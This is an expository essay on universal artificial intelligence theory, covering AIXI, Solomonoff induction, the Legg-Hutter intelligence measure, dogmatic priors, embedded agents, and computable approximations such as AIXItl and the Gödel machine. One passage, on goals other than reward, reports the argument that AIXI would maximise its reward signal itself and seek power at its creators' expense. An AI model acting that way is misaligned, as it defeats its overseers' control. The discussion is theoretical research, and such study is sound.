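AIXI is an agent, not a definition of intelligence. Shane Legg, then Hutter's doctoral student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked with him to connect it to what people mean by the word. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) started from ten informal definitions, mostly by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who created the first modern intelligence test in 1905, emphasised good judgement and adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler, whose tests are still in use, emphasised acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life.

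Legg and Hutter found that all of these involve an agent that interacts with an environment, has goals it can succeed or fail at, and has to learn because it can't know in advance what it will face. This led them to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the definition Hutter later offered the public.

Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions because these take a similar view, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Other psychologists disagreed, including Anne Anastasi, who called intelligence a combination of several functions rather than a single ability. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition is compatible with hers, because it concerns what an agent can achieve and not which abilities it uses. That seems right, but it also means their definition can't settle whether intelligence is one ability or several.

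Turning the definition into mathematics took several more choices:

- **Goals:** An agent may not understand language, so nobody can simply tell it what to do. Legg and Hutter give it a reward signal instead, as people train a dog with treats.
- **Environments:** They include every computable environment. This covers random ones, as long as a program can work out the probabilities.
- **Time:** The usual way to compare rewards now with rewards later is to shrink each reward by a fixed factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95 an agent looks only about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks will always need more. They therefore require that no environment ever pays out more than 1 in total, which makes the factor unnecessary.
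- **Weights:** There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Simpler ones count more.

Legg and Hutter defend the last choice by pointing out that intelligence tests already reward a preference for simplicity. For example, test-takers get credit for continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 but not with 58, even though some polynomial fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next.

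The universal intelligence measure combines these choices:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Suppose only two environments existed, with complexities of 3 and 8 bits. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 in the 8-bit environment and nothing in the other would score 1/256, or about 0.004. An agent that earned a tenth of the available reward in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the other would score 0.0125, about three times as much.

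This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low. It plays superbly in one fairly complicated environment but is useless in the simplest ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. They rank a learner higher still if it also remembers the previous two cycles, because it can then discover, for example, that an environment rewards alternating between two actions.

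A learner that plans ahead does better still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. Starting in the first cycle, resting twice earns about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that looks only one step ahead never chooses to climb. These rankings match most people's intuitions, though Legg and Hutter argue for them informally and don't calculate any of the agents' scores. They are also unsure how well a human would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

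Under this weighting, doing well at most of the tasks people care about, such as running a hospital, adds almost nothing to the score, because those tasks would take a very long program to describe. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in this one. They suggest that one could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

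AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure by construction. The measure is, in effect, the reward an agent can expect if it doesn't know which computable environment it is in and considers simpler ones more likely. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this expected reward. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations. So AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence that it is intelligent. The case for AIXI depends on whether the measure captures what intelligence is.

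AIXI has the top score on average, but an agent designed for one environment can beat it there. AIXI starts with essentially no knowledge of our world, and Hutter says a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the fair comparison is between AIXI and the method used to train a language model. A comparison with a finished model should first give AIXI the same training data.

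### What someone still has to choose

Hutter calls the theory complete, meaning that it fully defines the agent, whereas Bayesian statistics, for example, leaves the choice of prior open. But the theory fully defines the agent only after somebody has chosen a reference machine, a source of reward and a horizon.

The reference machine is the universal machine U, which determines how long each program is. In the toy example, the alternating program was 5 bits long and the program that switches to 1s was 8. On a machine with these lengths swapped, a learner that had seen the same six symbols would predict a 1 with probability 8/9.

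The standard defence is that changing the universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for anything, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program. *Realism about the external world* reports that theorists in this field regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. But the fixed number can be large. If it is 1,000 bits, a hypothesis's prior weight can fall by a factor of 2^1000, and a learner may need a lot of data to make up for that. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a bad enough machine can make the bounds on prediction errors arbitrarily large.

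Ebtekar and colleagues accept that there is no absolute notion of simplicity. They propose measuring a program's length relative to all the information the learner can already access, which they call the learner's information vantage point. For example, the full text of *Hamlet* is long and a compressed file is shorter, but a reader who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". On this view, a good hypothesis takes few extra bits to specify given what the learner already has.

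This is a better answer than picking a machine arbitrarily, and it fits the way people reason from what they know. But it makes the theory relative, because two learners with different background knowledge will have different priors even though both follow the theory correctly.

The formula doesn't specify what produces the reward either. For a robot, Hutter suggests some combination of its own condition, such as its battery level, and rewards and punishments from a teacher. Whoever sets up the agent has to make sure the reward increases when the agent does what they want, and AIXI's mathematics doesn't cover how to do this.

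The horizon is how far ahead the agent plans. In 2003 Hutter called it the only significant arbitrary choice in the theory, and gave an example of why an unlimited horizon doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent gets a reward only on days off, and earns k² days off by working k days in a row. An agent with 110 days to live should work for 10 days and take 100 off. If it kept working for 2 days and resting for 4, it would get only about 73 days off. But an agent that lives forever can always get a longer holiday by working one more day first, so it keeps putting the holiday off and never gets any reward.

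Shrinking later rewards by a fixed factor avoids this, but the factor is just as arbitrary as a fixed lifetime. Hutter also considered a horizon that grows with the agent's age. This has some appeal, since a 20-year-old rarely plans more than 20 years ahead, but he was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start.

### Goals other than reward

Even when the reward is well chosen, AIXI tries to maximise the signal itself rather than what the signal stands for. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, mentions the argument that AIXI would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. This is one of Wyeth and Hutter's reasons for extending AIXI to other goals.

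A utility function, which assigns a number to an entire history of actions and observations, can replace the sum of rewards. The agent still averages over all programs and picks the best course of action, but it no longer needs a reward signal. A sum of rewards is one possible utility function. Another gives higher values to histories with surprising observations, as in the "knowledge-seeking agents" of AI researcher Laurent Orseau.

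The extension works only if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, a long enough beginning of a history must almost determine its utility. Without this condition, there may be no best course of action. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 gives 0.5 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing gives nothing. This is the same problem as endlessly postponing the holiday. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best course of action always exists when the utility function is continuous.

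The extension allows better goals, but someone still has to write the utility function, which can depend only on the agent's actions and perceptions.

It also exposes a question that sums of rewards had mostly hidden, which is how to interpret a program that prints a few percepts and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify and exclude all such programs in advance. Researchers have often treated the silence as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance, meaning that the program has stopped making predictions while the agent lives on.

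The choice can change what the agent does. Suppose a safe button always pays 1, while a risky one pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the program before it pays. A reward counts for 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on, so always pressing the safe button is worth 1. If silence means death, always pressing the risky button is worth only 2/3. If silence means ignorance, the agent can still expect some reward afterwards. Even if it pessimistically assumes this environment's lowest possible reward, 1 at each step, the risky button is worth 4/3, which makes it the better choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence usually coincides with death, but they don't think ignorance by itself justifies this kind of pessimism either.

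## What has been proved about the theory, and on what assumptions?

The strongest theorem about Solomonoff induction bounds its total prediction error. If some program generates the data, whether or not it uses chance, the total squared error over infinitely many predictions stays below a constant times the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind in 1978. The theorems about AIXI, which has to act as well as predict, are much weaker, and several of the best known are negative results.

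### Why the errors run out

The mixture sums nonnegative contributions from all programs, so the probability it gives to any data is at least the true program's weight times the probability that program gives to the data. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance, and the error bound follows from it.

In the example with three programs, suppose the 5-bit alternating program generates the data. Its weight is 1/32 and it gives the sequence 010101… a probability of 1, so the mixture gives every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least 1/32. Total log loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, so it never exceeds 5 bits, however long the sequence. With the three weights scaled up to add to 1, the total is about 2.4 bits. The learner loses 2.2 bits when the first 1 arrives, 0.2 when the seventh symbol is a 0, and nothing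 after that.

A prediction that gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less has a loss of at least 1 bit. A learner predicting the output of a deterministic 1,000-bit program can therefore make at most 1,000 such predictions. The theorem doesn't limit when these mistakes happen. For example, a short program can print a million 0s and then switch to 1s, and the learner will give the first 1 a very low probability.

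If the environment involves chance, the learner has to predict its probabilities rather than its outcomes. By the same inequality, the learner's log loss exceeds that of the true environment by at most K bits, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Every gap between the predicted and true probabilities adds to this excess on average. For example, giving heads a probability of 0.6 when the coin is fair is a squared error of 0.01 and adds about 0.03 bits per throw. For binary data, *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* puts the total expected squared error below ½ ln 2 × K, or about 0.35K. If K is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347, so on average the learner's probabilities are off by 0.1 or more fewer than 35,000 times.

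Unlike many results in statistics, this one doesn't assume that observations are independent or that the process behind them stays the same. It does assume that the source is computable, and Sterkenburg considers it hard to judge whether nature is computable. A version about regret drops that assumption. On any sequence, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends only on that predictor's weight in the mixture. The proof again follows from dominance in one line.

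Both versions apply only to the exact mixture, and no program that can actually be run can have the same guarantee. An opponent can run any such program and always produce the symbol to which the program assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the program loses at least 1 bit on every symbol. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

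In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) analyzed predictors that come close to the ideal. If a predictor's total expected log loss is only 0.001 bits worse than the ideal's on data drawn from the mixture itself, its extra squared error is also tiny when averaged over environments according to the prior. In a single environment, however, the extra error can grow in proportion to 0.001 × 2^K.

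The construction uses a rare beginning, for example one with a probability of 2^−30 under the mixture, or about one in a billion. After this beginning, and only then, the predictor treats the next million symbols as coin flips. This flaw adds less than 0.001 bits to the predictor's total loss on average, because the beginning almost never occurs. But in an environment that always begins this way, the predictor learns nothing for a million steps. An excellent average score is therefore weak evidence about how a predictor will do in an unusual environment.

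### No Free Lunch

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learner does better than any other on average when all possible worlds are weighted equally. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting, using their function on the numbers from 0 to 18. After three known values, each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions fit. Each possible output for the unseen input 0 occurs in 19^15 of those functions, so if they are all weighted equally, the known values don't favor any output for 0.

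Statisticians often respond by choosing a small family of hypotheses, because a small family is unlikely to fit the data by luck. In this example, where arithmetic wraps around at 19, there are only 361 straight lines. But the cubic that turns 0 into 9 also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². Whichever of the two families contains the truth will predict well, and the other will predict badly. Choosing a small family therefore protects against lucky fits, but it doesn't help to find the one that contains the truth. Most people's feeling that the family of cubics is rigged is itself an inductive bias.

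A more natural defence is that straight lines have worked before. Suppose the learner has already solved many such problems, seen the whole function each time, and always found a straight line. If we number the problems, we can treat each problem's number as an input and its entire function as the output. Predicting the next problem's function is then another case of guessing an unknown function from a few of its values, so the same count applies. There are 19^19 possible functions, about 2 septillion, and each comes next in an equal share of the histories that fit the learner's experience.

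Evolution can't avoid this problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions, all equally common. Every day the creatures face one input, and those that give the wrong output die. After three days, every survivor gives the right outputs for 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day a new input arrives and only one in 19 survives, no better than chance. Selection helps with new inputs only if some functions were more common than others in the original population. Some probably were, since molecules arranged by chance form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

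None of this contradicts the error bound, because the bound guarantees very little in most worlds. Writing down all 19 outputs of a typical function takes about 81 bits, and hardly any of these functions have a much shorter description. A learner that spreads its guesses evenly over the 19 possible outputs also loses about 81 bits in total. So for a typical function, the bound doesn't guarantee that Solomonoff induction will do better than guessing. The bound is useful only in worlds that have short descriptions, and no theorem shows that ours is one of them.

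### Can more data make up for a bad machine?

The reference machine determines which descriptions are short. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls a machine "gruesome" if an odd pattern, such as ten 0s and then 1s forever, has a shorter program on it than 0s forever. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise.

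Defenders of Solomonoff induction argue that the choice of machine is harmless because learners with different machines come to agree as data accumulate. They answer the objection that nobody can run the method by pointing to computable approximations. Neth points out that these replies conflict. Computable approximations don't always come to agree, so anyone who uses them can't rely on convergence to make the choice of machine harmless.

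Averaging over all the machines instead of choosing one still requires choosing each machine's initial weight, although the weights can then shift as the learner sees more data. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that any such average is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some machine.

### A prior that AIXI never escapes

In pure prediction, a poor choice of universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the predictor's total loss. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable limit. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can hold a false belief forever about actions it never takes.

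Their "dogmatic prior" can lock AIXI into almost any behaviour that a program can produce. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and somebody wants the agent to keep pressing a left button that it expects to pay 0.02 a time. A right button would in fact pay 1 every time. The construction goes as follows:

1. Start with the ordinary mixture over all environments.
2. Define a trap world. While the agent presses left, everything happens there with exactly the same probabilities as in the ordinary mixture. If the agent ever presses right, it gets a reward of 0 forever.
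3. Give the trap world 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture.
4. Let the agent press left and learn from the results. The trap world and the ordinary mixture predict these results equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 however long it continues.
5. Compare the two buttons. Pressing left is worth 0.02 a time in either case. Pressing right brings nothing with probability 100/101 and at most 1 a time with probability 1/101, so it is worth less than 0.01.

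The agent presses left forever, and its calculations are correct. It would try the right button only if its expected reward from the left one fell to about 0.01. The prior also meets the formal requirements, since it still gives every computable environment some weight.

Requiring a machine that can easily imitate familiar ones would not exclude such priors. The machine behind this prior can run any program written for the ordinary machine with only about 7 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends on how long a description the behaviour enforced by the prior requires, and pressing left forever has a short description.

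A dogmatic prior also works this way when the agent's task is to predict bits for a reward. If a policy gets only every third bit right, a matching dogmatic prior makes AIXI keep following it, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem in this task, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect it.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior", which scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that an agent with a fixed lifetime considers them all equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, never acts.

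Nobody would choose one of these priors by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they can imitate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Milder cases, such as the agent that won't try a new button unless it has more than 128 presses left, don't require an exotic prior.

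### What "optimal" still means

AIXI is guaranteed the top score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure only if the agent and the measure use the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, the measure can be defined with a machine that gives the policy almost the highest possible score.

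Hutter showed in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever universal Turing machine is used to define it. This means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always presses left. For any agent and any rival that would behave differently at some point, there is a computable environment that plays out identically for both until that point, then gives the agent a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

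Another proposed standard is that an agent eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. No agent can fully meet it, but Tor Lattimore designed one that meets it on average over time by adding exploration that AIXI lacks. Even this weaker standard may be a poor one, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where every action is as good as any other. Lattimore's agent also has to try actions even when it has strong evidence that they are extremely harmful or dangerous.

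AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the course of action it is following. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it looks further and further ahead and knows that its world belongs to a class in which, roughly, no mistake is permanent. Neither condition holds for a robot that can permanently damage itself, for example by falling down a flight of stairs.

### Simplicity relative to what the learner knows

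Ebtekar and colleagues answer the No Free Lunch problem by changing what the learner has to compete against. They build on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who argued that a method can't be expected to beat every conceivable rival, only those that somebody could actually use. This is their reason for measuring a program's length from the learner's information vantage point. Their main theorem, with all quantities in bits, is:

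learner's log loss − rival's log loss ≤ information about the data in the rival's program + a constant

"Information" here means the number of bits by which the learner's own log loss on the data would fall if it could read the rival's program. Suppose the data are next season's football results. A rival whose code contains 100 bits of those results can win by about 100 bits. A gigabyte of irrelevant random numbers in another rival's code would give it no advantage, but the older bound, based on the length of the rival's program, would have allowed it to win by 8 billion bits.

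The proof is short. A learner that could read the rival's program would do at least as well as the rival, apart from the constant, because running that program would be one of its hypotheses. The theorem defines the information in the program as the difference that reading it makes to the learner's performance, so much of the result follows from this definition. A more substantial companion theorem shows that a short program can't be expected to create much of this information from what the learner already has, even with random numbers. To build a predictor that beats the learner by a wide margin, someone has to know something about the data that the learner doesn't.

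Ebtekar and colleagues' defence is better than assuming that the world is simple, because it allows the world to be anything. They also claim less than *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which concludes that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of induction. They accept that their learner may predict badly, and guarantee only that no realistic alternative would do much better.

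The learner's predictions also depend on how it uses its past data. Suppose it has seen a million 0s. If it treats them as the start of the sequence it is predicting, it becomes nearly certain that the next symbol is 0. If it uses them only as reference material for a new sequence, it must still give a substantial probability to the first symbol being 1. Starting a new sequence for each task gives a separate guarantee for each one, but the total error allowed then grows with the number of tasks.

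Sterkenburg is one of the critics they cite, and his objections still apply. Every predictor favours simplicity under some measure of it, so an appeal to simplicity doesn't justify any particular prior. Solomonoff induction is reliable because of dominance, which requires every hypothesis to have some weight but doesn't require simpler ones to have more. Sterkenburg also objects that nobody could follow the ideal method, which is a problem for an argument that dismisses some rivals for the same reason.

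The advice to approximate the ideal is also very weak, because any working predictor counts as an approximation on some machine. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to ask which inductive biases suit which kinds of data. Ebtekar and colleagues would agree that every method needs an inductive bias, but they think the theory explains which bias a general learner should have.

The new theorem also covers only log loss, where a learner can limit its losses by hedging. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, some sequence makes the learner wrong every time, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would get at least half of that sequence right. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that a similar bound holds for other kinds of loss, but they haven't proved one. The theorem also doesn't help AIXI with a dogmatic prior, because that agent fails by never pressing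 right, even though it predicts the results of pressing left well.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's hypotheses all treat the agent's actions as outside inputs, so none of them includes the agent that chooses those actions. When AIXI plans, it assumes that its formula will pick all its later actions, so it can't consider that damage to its computer might change how it makes decisions. A real machine is an embedded agent, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about. The world can damage it, and other agents can predict or copy it.

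The problem is most serious when two such agents interact. Each agent's environment includes the other, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so the true environment is missing from both agents' hypotheses. The error bound no longer applies, because it requires the true environment to have some weight, a condition that game theorists call a "grain of truth". Simply adding more hypotheses doesn't solve this, because an agent that averages over a larger class usually falls outside that class as well.

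*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, replaces environments with whole universes that include the agent. The agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, and it learns about itself from what it does. To get the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult it. If a program queries the oracle about its own output and then prints the opposite, no fixed answer can be right, so the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the program's output is equally random. With this oracle, the class of hypotheses can include universes that contain agents of the same kind, and the agents' predictions of one another are consistent.

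Predicting oneself also changes what counts as a good decision. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the same program each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its twin gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because it earns more points whatever the twin does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. If it thinks its twin will make the same choice with probability r, it expects 3r points from cooperating and 5 − 4r from defecting, so it should cooperate whenever r is above 5/7.

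Such beliefs are natural because the prior prefers shorter programs, and so favours universes in which agents resemble each other. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000.

This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that one twin's choice doesn't affect the other's, so each twin would still do better by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for embedded agents. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, and the grain of truth doesn't resolve it.

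The agents are also guaranteed only to approach a state in which each responds almost as well as possible given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, which is the same weakness that makes the dogmatic prior a problem. No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. The framework shows that ideal agents can reason consistently about a world that contains them, but a real agent is much smaller than its world and has to leave most of that world out of its model.

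## Can the theory be turned into a program that runs?

No program can compute Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, but Hutter, Schmidhuber and others have designed programs that keep some of the theory's guarantees and would run on an ordinary computer with enough memory. All of these programs are far too slow to use, and faster hardware alone would not fix this.

### Why no program can compute the ideal

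To calculate Solomonoff's prediction, a learner has to know which programs will ever print the data, and some programs run for a very long time before they print anything. The toy example with the data 010101 could include another program, 4 bits long, that has run for a billion steps without printing anything. The probability that the next symbol is 0 should be 0.32 if this program will eventually print 0101011, and 0.89 if it will never print anything.

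Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle all such questions. Suppose a program could tell whether any given program ever prints anything. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first on its own code, prints a symbol if the answer is "never", and otherwise prints nothing. Either answer would be wrong. Single cases can be hard too. A short program can look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and print only if it finds one. Determining whether it ever prints would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

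A learner can still approximate the prediction. It runs every program for a while, adds up the weights of those that have printed the data so far, and makes a provisional prediction. Then it runs the programs for longer and updates the prediction. The provisional predictions converge on the right one, which makes the prediction "limit computable". But the learner can't calculate how close it is at each stage. If it could calculate a margin of error that shrank to zero, it could wait until the margin was small enough, and the prediction would be computable after all.

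Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise it can't guide practical research. AIXI as usually defined fails this test. Suppose two actions are exactly equally good. The estimates of their values keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts, so the action that looks better can keep changing forever, and the agent's choice may never settle. No general method can detect such a tie. An agent that switches only when the other action looks better by more than 0.01 eventually settles on an action within about 0.01 of the best. The usual formula for an action's value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, and Leike and Hutter also had to replace it for an agent with an unlimited lifetime.

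Excluding programs that print a few symbols and then print nothing more also makes prediction harder. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the same two researchers showed that, with those programs excluded, the predictions are not even limit computable on some universal machines.

### Searching through every program

The obvious remedy is to limit how long each program may run. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method of this kind, now called Levin search, for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It works in rounds:

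1. Set a budget of computing steps.
2. Give each program of l bits a fraction 2^−l of the budget, and check any answer it prints.
3. If no answer is right, double the budget and start again.

The fractions add up to no more than 1, so no round exceeds its budget. Suppose some 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the steps needed to check its answer. It gets enough time once the budget reaches 2^30, or about 1.07 billion steps, and all the rounds together take fewer than 2.15 billion. Nobody needs to know in advance which program it is. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives Solomonoff's general proof, which works the same way and shows that the search takes at most a small multiple of 2^l times as long as the l-bit program it finds.

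That factor is manageable only for very short programs. A 100-bit program is only as long as about 12 characters of ordinary text, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 such programs. A computer that tried 10^18 of them a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and about 41 million years for programs of 110 bits.

In 1985 Solomonoff proposed a way to reduce the computation. People don't solve each new problem from scratch, so a machine should store its solutions and build new programs out of references to them. A machine with 1,000 stored solutions can refer to any of them in about 10 bits, so a program that combines three of them takes about 30 bits. If the same program would have taken 100 bits from scratch, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about 10^9. This reduction depends on a teacher who presents problems in order, each only a little harder than the last.

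Levin search also can't choose actions for an agent like AIXI. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that checking how much reward one way of behaving brings over a lifetime takes the whole lifetime, so the agent has no time to try another.

### AIXI with limits

Hutter got round this problem with AIXItl, the limited version of AIXI, by replacing trials with proofs. Each candidate program has to output an action together with an estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. Picking the program with the highest estimate would favour programs that exaggerate, so Hutter admits only those that provably never overestimate. The user chooses a maximum program length l, a maximum time t per action and a maximum proof length. AIXItl then does the following:

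1. Write out every string of the maximum proof length, and keep those that prove some program's estimates are never too high.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l.
3. In every cycle, run the remaining programs for at most t steps each, and take the action of the one with the highest estimate.

AIXItl acts on the highest estimate that any program within the limits can justify. Its code is very short because its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits. In a narrow sense, then, Hutter has already derived a short, general program from the theory.

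Choosing each action takes up to about 2^l × t steps. A computer that ran 10^18 100-bit programs a second would take 40,000 years to choose one action. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

The guarantee also has gaps. AIXItl ignores a program that acts very well but can't justify a high estimate of its future reward within the time allowed. It can also switch programs in the middle of a task, which Hutter compares to taking over a chess game from a player with a different strategy.

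Hutter says that this work reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions", but one of his own examples shows how hard those questions can be. Breaking RSA encryption requires finding the two prime factors of a very large public number. This would be easy for AIXI, because "try every possible factor" is a very short program and AIXI takes no account of running time. With the numbers in everyday use, that program would take far longer than the age of the universe to run, so the theory leaves out much of what makes problems hard.

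### Within a factor of five

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a program with a much better speed guarantee. The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be right. Three processes then share the computer:

- One process gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same answer as the specification and finishes within a stated time limit.
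- Another gets 10% and works out what those time limits are for the current input.
- The last gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, then for 4 and so on, changing programs whenever a better one turns up.

Restarting with doubled limits costs up to a factor of 4, and having only 80% of the computer turns the 4 into 5. The total time on an input x is at most:

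5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to work out t(x)) + c

Here t(x) is the proven time limit of any program p that provably solves the problem, and c and d depend on p but not on x. For example, the usual way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps. Mathematicians know methods that take fewer steps for large tables, and there may be better ones that nobody has found. If a better one exists, and its correctness and time limit can be proved, Hutter's program will take at most about 5 times that limit on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered the method.

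The problem is the fixed number of steps, c, which roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof. A one-page proof of about 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits long, which makes c more than 10^7,000 steps, even for the smallest table. Hutter calls these constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning against notation that hides them.

Chedid rewrote the algorithm so that the fixed cost seems to disappear, leaving only a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length. But the calculation assumes the search finishes within the winning program's time limit. Writing out a proof of l bits takes this search more than 2^l steps, so the assumption fails for any input of practical size.

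Hutter's guarantee covers only programs with proofs. This limits the guarantee, but without the restriction there would sometimes be no best program to compare with. Manuel Blum showed in the 1960s that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one.

### A prior that penalises slow programs

Another approach changes the prior, so that slow programs count for less. Schmidhuber proposed such a "speed prior" in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a simpler variant, in which a program of l bits that takes t steps to print the data has this weight:

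2^−l / t

Under the variant, a 5-bit program that takes a million steps has about a tenth the weight of a 15-bit program that takes 100 steps. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Schmidhuber's original penalises length more heavily, with a weight of roughly 2^−2l / t.

This puts a known limit on the error. Programs that take more than a million steps have a combined weight of at most one millionth, so a learner can stop at some point and know how much it might be missing.

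But the learner has a guarantee only for data that some program can produce in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. When such data involve no chance, the learner's wrong guesses increase only with the logarithm of the data's length. Filan and colleagues proved a similar bound for data that involve chance, but only for their variant.

The predictions still take a very long time to compute. For Schmidhuber's version, the best upper bound Filan and colleagues found on the computing time roughly quadruples with each extra symbol of data, and the bound for their own variant grows much faster. They also proved that neither version can be fast on all data, using an argument that resembles Putnam's. If the predictions were fast to compute, an opponent could use them to quickly produce data that made the learner wrong every time. But the guarantee allows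 only a few mistakes on data that is fast to produce, so a predictor that can learn all such data can't itself be fast to compute.

When a fast program produced the data, Schmidhuber's version is much quicker, and its running time grows only as a power of the data's length. But the bound on that time also includes a factor of 2^(2l), where l is the length of the program in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60.

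### The Gödel machine

Levin search, AIXItl and Hutter's "fastest" algorithm cannot improve their own search procedures. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to remove this restriction. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and whatever its makers know about its surroundings. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making that change now brings a higher expected reward than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the change, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

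If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that making the current rewrite is better than leaving the code unchanged therefore also shows that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, though this holds only relative to the axioms and searcher that the machine starts with.

Some of these proofs should be easy. If a change doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes almost no time to make, it is worth making whatever the machine does later. Schmidhuber also imagines a machine that starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, in a world where pressing a lever brings reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon AIXItl's very long preparations and press the lever.

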